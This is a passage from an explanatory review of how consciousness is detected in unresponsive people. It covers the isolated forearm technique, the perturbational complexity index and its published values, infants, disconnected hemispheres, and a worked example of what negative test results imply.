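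Pandit suggests that paralysis itself rouses the brain. When lower brain centres send a signal to move, they also send a copy to the cortex, which compares it with the sensations that come back. In a fully paralysed patient nothing moves, and this mismatch wakes the cortex. With one hand free the mismatch is smaller, so the patient becomes alert enough to obey but not enough to be distressed. This explanation is speculative, but if it is right, the forearm technique detects a state that the paralysing drug helped to produce, and its response rates are weak evidence about patients who aren't paralysed. Researchers could test the idea by giving the same patients the same command before and after the paralysing drug, while keeping the anaesthetic steady.

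Pandit does not assume that the squeezes are voluntary or signs of consciousness. But if a patient signals pain when asked about it, the simplest explanation is that the patient felt pain and then forgot it. Such forgetting also matters for the other tests in this section, because researchers often count people as unconscious if they remember nothing after an anaesthetic.

Pandit argues that a patient who neither moves nor responds to repeated commands is adequately anaesthetised. That may be all a surgeon needs to know, but the patient may still be experiencing something. *Dreaming during anaesthesia* (Sikka, Hu and Heifets, 2026) reviewed 157 studies with 87,866 participants. In most large clinical trials, between 3 and 8% of patients remembered a dream, whereas in experiments with volunteers the figure was often 40 to 80%. Experimenters usually ask sooner, which produces more dream reports,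 and they use different drugs. The dreams were mostly pleasant, and people who had them were no more likely to have been aware of the surgery.

### How PCI works

PCI does not require the person to hear, understand or move. Casali (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, based it on the idea that consciousness needs brain areas that influence one another without all doing the same thing. To find out whether a brain has such areas, researchers disturb one place in the cortex and measure what happens elsewhere:

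1. **Pulse.** A coil against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse, which makes a current flow in the patch of cortex beneath it. The researchers repeat this 150 times or more.
2. **Response.** EEG electrodes record the first 300 milliseconds after each pulse. Averaging the recordings removes most of the activity that has nothing to do with the pulse.
3. **Sources.** A computer model estimates how strongly each of several thousand points on the cortex was active.
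4. **Threshold.** The program writes 1 for each point at each moment when its activity was too strong to be chance, and 0 otherwise. This produces a grid with a row for every point and a column for every moment.
5. **Compression.** The Lempel–Ziv method counts the distinct patterns in the grid.
6. **Normalising.** The program divides this count by roughly what a random grid would produce if it had the same size and the same share of 1s.

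The last two steps amount to a short formula:

PCI = patterns × log₂(cells) ÷ (cells × H)

H is the entropy of the grid. It equals 1 when half the cells contain a 1, and it is smaller when 1s are rarer or more common. Suppose a grid has 100,000 cells and 1,500 distinct patterns. If a tenth of the cells contain a 1, H is about 0.47 and PCI is about 0.53. If half do, H is 1 and PCI is only 0.25, because a grid that is half 1s can hold more distinct patterns.

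PCI can be low because the response stays near the pulse or because it spreads everywhere in the same form. One of Casali's volunteers scored 0.51 awake. In non-REM sleep, a pulse of the same strength produced a brief local response and a score of 0.21. A much stronger pulse set off a slow wave across the whole cortex, but the score rose only to 0.23, because a large repetitive response compresses almost as well as a small one.

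### Results in sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury

Casali's team collected the following values.

| Condition | People | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam (a sedative) | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Propofol | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Locked-in syndrome (aware, able to communicate only with the eyes) | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |
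| Recovered from a minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |

The value fell under all three drugs, even though they do not all act on the brain in the same way. According to *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, midazolam and propofol strengthen the effect of the brain's main inhibitory chemical, while xenon acts on potassium channels. Under lighter propofol sedation, when people responded only to loud calling or gentle prodding, PCI was in between, at 0.34 to 0.42. One person scored 0.46 in REM sleep and described a dream on waking.

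The usual cut-off is 0.31, the highest value in any condition that Casali's team counted as unconscious. *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* confirms that researchers generally take a lower value to indicate unconsciousness. The lowest value in a minimally conscious patient was 0.32, and this narrow gap makes Casarotto's larger study important. Its benchmark sample included healthy people and brain-injured patients who could communicate, some tested while awake and others while dreaming or unconscious. The cut-off from that sample identified 36 of a separate group of 38 minimally conscious patients (94.7%).

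Ketamine provides the best test of whether PCI follows experience or behaviour. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* describes recordings from 15 volunteers who received xenon, propofol or ketamine, five per drug. All 15 stopped responding. Those given xenon or propofol later reported no experience, but those given ketamine described vivid dreams, and their PCI had stayed high.

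The unconscious half of the comparison has a weakness. Casali's team treated non-REM sleep as a condition in which consciousness is plainly lost, but sleepers describe some experience after almost half of awakenings from deep sleep, so some of the six sleepers may have been dreaming despite a low PCI. Casarotto's benchmark avoids this assumption by using reports. But ketamine dreams are vivid and easy to remember, whereas a faint or empty experience under propofol might leave no memory to report.

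Brain damage causes a more practical problem. A pulse to dead or badly injured tissue may produce hardly any response, even if the rest of the cortex works, and researchers cannot calculate a reliable PCI without a clear response. They try to avoid this by using a brain scan to position the coil away from the damage.

The high scores of nine of Casarotto's vegetative patients are the most important clinical finding, because they give doctors a reason to look harder for small movements or hidden command following. The scores do not show what these patients experience, or whether they were experiencing anything during the test.

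### Would PCI be high in an empty state?

Nobody seems to have published a PCI value for an episode that a meditator described as having no content. Researchers have applied magnetic pulses to the brain during meditation, including open presence, and found that it responded differently than at rest. They measured how far the two responses diverged, not how complex each one was.

There are good reasons to expect a high PCI value. PCI depends on how the cortex responds when disturbed, not on how active it already is. *Consciousness and complexity* notes that ongoing brain activity tends to become less complex when people close their eyes, while PCI stays the same. PCI also does not seem to depend on how rich the experience is. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* reports no significant change in PCI after psilocybin, a psychedelic that can make experience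 much more vivid and strange. Integrated information theory, which allows a quiet cortex to support pure awareness, would also predict a high value.

If a meditator's PCI turned out to be high, the state would look unlike deep sleep, but this would not show that the meditator was experiencing anything at that moment. A person whose mind goes blank for a few seconds during a dull task may also have a high PCI, since most of the cortex is still in its waking state. The three men who say they can stop all experience for 15 minutes would be a useful comparison. If their PCI stayed high throughout, either PCI can be high without experience or the men were experiencing something they later forgot.

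A low value would be just as hard to interpret. It might mean that the meditator had briefly been unconscious, or that PCI misses experiences of this kind. The main evidence for the second explanation would be the meditator's own report, which PCI was supposed to check.

The measurement would be awkward but possible. Delivering 150 pulses at one every two seconds takes five minutes, and each pulse clicks loudly and taps the scalp. Advanced practitioners of Shamatha, whose teachers describe states lasting for hours, would be better subjects than people who drift in and out of silence, provided that the clicking did not end the state. The investigator would have to ask afterwards whether they had noticed the pulses, because someone who noticed all 150 was not having an experience without content.

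Even a clear result in meditators might not apply to patients. A meditator's cortex is quiet but intact, whereas a severely injured patient might have a simple experience that depends on one small surviving network. A pulse would then produce a small response and a low PCI. Evers and colleagues warn that inferring consciousness from a theory's own threshold is circular without independent evidence. Researchers largely avoided this circularity with PCI by basing the cut-off on people's reports. No such reports exist for minimal experience in a damaged brain, so a confident reading of a low score would have to rest on theory.

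### Infants and disconnected hemispheres

*Consciousness science* lists infants and fetuses among those for whom a reliable test for consciousness would matter most. Infants cannot follow instructions, and the PCI cut-off comes from data on adults, so researchers mostly look for brain responses that accompany conscious perception in older people.

In 2013 Sid Kouider and colleagues flashed faces at infants aged 5, 12 and 15 months. In adults, a late brain response appears suddenly once a face is shown long enough for them to see it. The infants had a similar response, but it came much later, and in the youngest it was weak and took nearly a second. Other researchers have played a repeated pattern of tones, then broken it, and found responses to the break in newborns and in some fetuses near the end of pregnancy.

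The experiments on reporting make this evidence less convincing than it once seemed. If a late response in adults comes partly from what people do with a perception, an infant without that response may still see the face, and an infant with it may only be processing the face more thoroughly. The tone experiments have a similar problem, because a baby needs memory to notice that a pattern has changed but presumably not to feel hungry.

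Estimates of when consciousness begins range from the last third of pregnancy to the second year of life. Researchers who favour early dates assume that experience can begin once nerve fibres from the senses have connected with the cortex. Those who favour late dates usually require some ability to think about one's own mind, as certain higher-order theories do. Anyone persuaded by the evidence from children without a cortex could argue for an even earlier date. Researchers largely agree about when each ability or connection develops, but they disagree about which are necessary for experience, and another brain recording from infants will not settle that.

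In a more unusual case, the person can answer but part of their cortex cannot. In some children with severe epilepsy, surgeons disconnect most of one half of the brain but leave it in place with its blood supply. The child wakes up and talks using the other half. The disconnected half receives almost nothing from the senses and cannot control the body, so it could not report any experiences it might have.

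Brain scans show that the disconnected half of the brain keeps much of its normal network organisation, but Scientific American notes that such networks also persist in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. A study published in October 2025 used EEG to follow ten children who had surgery to disconnect half of the brain. While the children were awake, the disconnected half produced slow waves like those of deep sleep. This is evidence against a hidden second stream of experience, and it fits the finding that slow waves often precede sleepers' reports that they experienced nothing. It isn't conclusive, because cortex that has lost its input might produce slow waves even if it can still support some dim experience.

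### What a negative result is worth

An invented example shows how much depends on a test's ability to detect minimal experience. Suppose 200 of 1,000 unresponsive patients have some experience, and a test gives a positive result for 95% of them and, wrongly, for 5% of the other 800.

| Patients | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 200 with experience | 190 | 10 |
| 800 without experience | 40 | 760 |

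Before the test, each patient has a 20% chance of having experiences. Of the 230 patients who test positive, 190 have experiences, so a positive result raises the chance to 83%. Of the 770 who test negative, 10 have experiences, so a negative result lowers it to about 1%. A doctor might reasonably tell a family that a patient with a negative result is almost certainly unconscious.

But the 95%, called the test's *sensitivity*, would have come from people with fairly ordinary experiences. Suppose the 200 patients have only minimal experiences and the test detects half of them. It misses the other 100, so the chance that a patient with a negative result has experiences is 100 ÷ 860, or 12%. The doctor's statement would be wrong for about one patient in eight, which is far too often. If the test detected only a tenth of them, the chance would be 19%, and the doctor would learn almost nothing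 from a negative result. Tests that rely on commands may be close to this last case.

The starting figure of 20% is also uncertain. It happens to equal the share of patients diagnosed as being in a coma or vegetative state who followed commands in the study by Bodien and colleagues. But that share leaves out patients who had experiences and could not follow a command, and the patients who reached the study's research centres were not typical.

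Nobody knows how sensitive these measures are to minimal experience. Because of the calibration problem, researchers cannot identify a group of patients who definitely had such experiences. Some patients recover and can report what they remember, but the forearm studies suggest that people forget a great deal. Meditators can describe very simple experiences, but their brains are healthy, so a measure that works on them may not work on patients.

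Using several tests can help if they make different mistakes. Suppose two tests each detect half of the patients with minimal experience and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, and their errors are unrelated. Both tests would miss 50 of the 200 patients with experience and would be negative for 722 of the 800 without it. After two negative results, the chance of experience would be 50 ÷ 772, or 6%, about half what it was after one. After two positive results, it would be 96%.

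If both tests miss the same 100 patients, however, a second negative result does little to reduce the chance that a missed patient is conscious. This is a serious worry in practice, because MRI and EEG tests of command following both fail in patients who have lost language. PCI and measures of slow waves may both fail when part of the cortex is in a sleep-like pattern while another part still supports some experience. The usefulness of a measure also varies with the type of injury. The strength of the alpha rhythm seems most informative in patients whose brains went without oxygen, whereas the balance between slow and fast activity is more informative in others.

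Disagreement between tests is currently hard to interpret. Among the patients who had both MRI and EEG tests of command following, the two results agreed barely more often than expected by chance. The patients' awareness may have come and gone between sessions, or the tests may measure different abilities. Repeating both tests on several days would help distinguish these explanations.

Researchers could make better use of people who can report by recording PCI, slow waves and responses to broken patterns of sound in three groups: meditators during pure awareness, sleepers who describe "nothingness", and volunteers who wake from an anaesthetic remembering only that they had been aware. If a measure stayed at its waking level in all three groups, it would be a reasonable candidate for testing patients. If it dropped to the level of dreamless sleep in people who gave convincing reports of awareness,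 doctors would know not to rely on a negative result.
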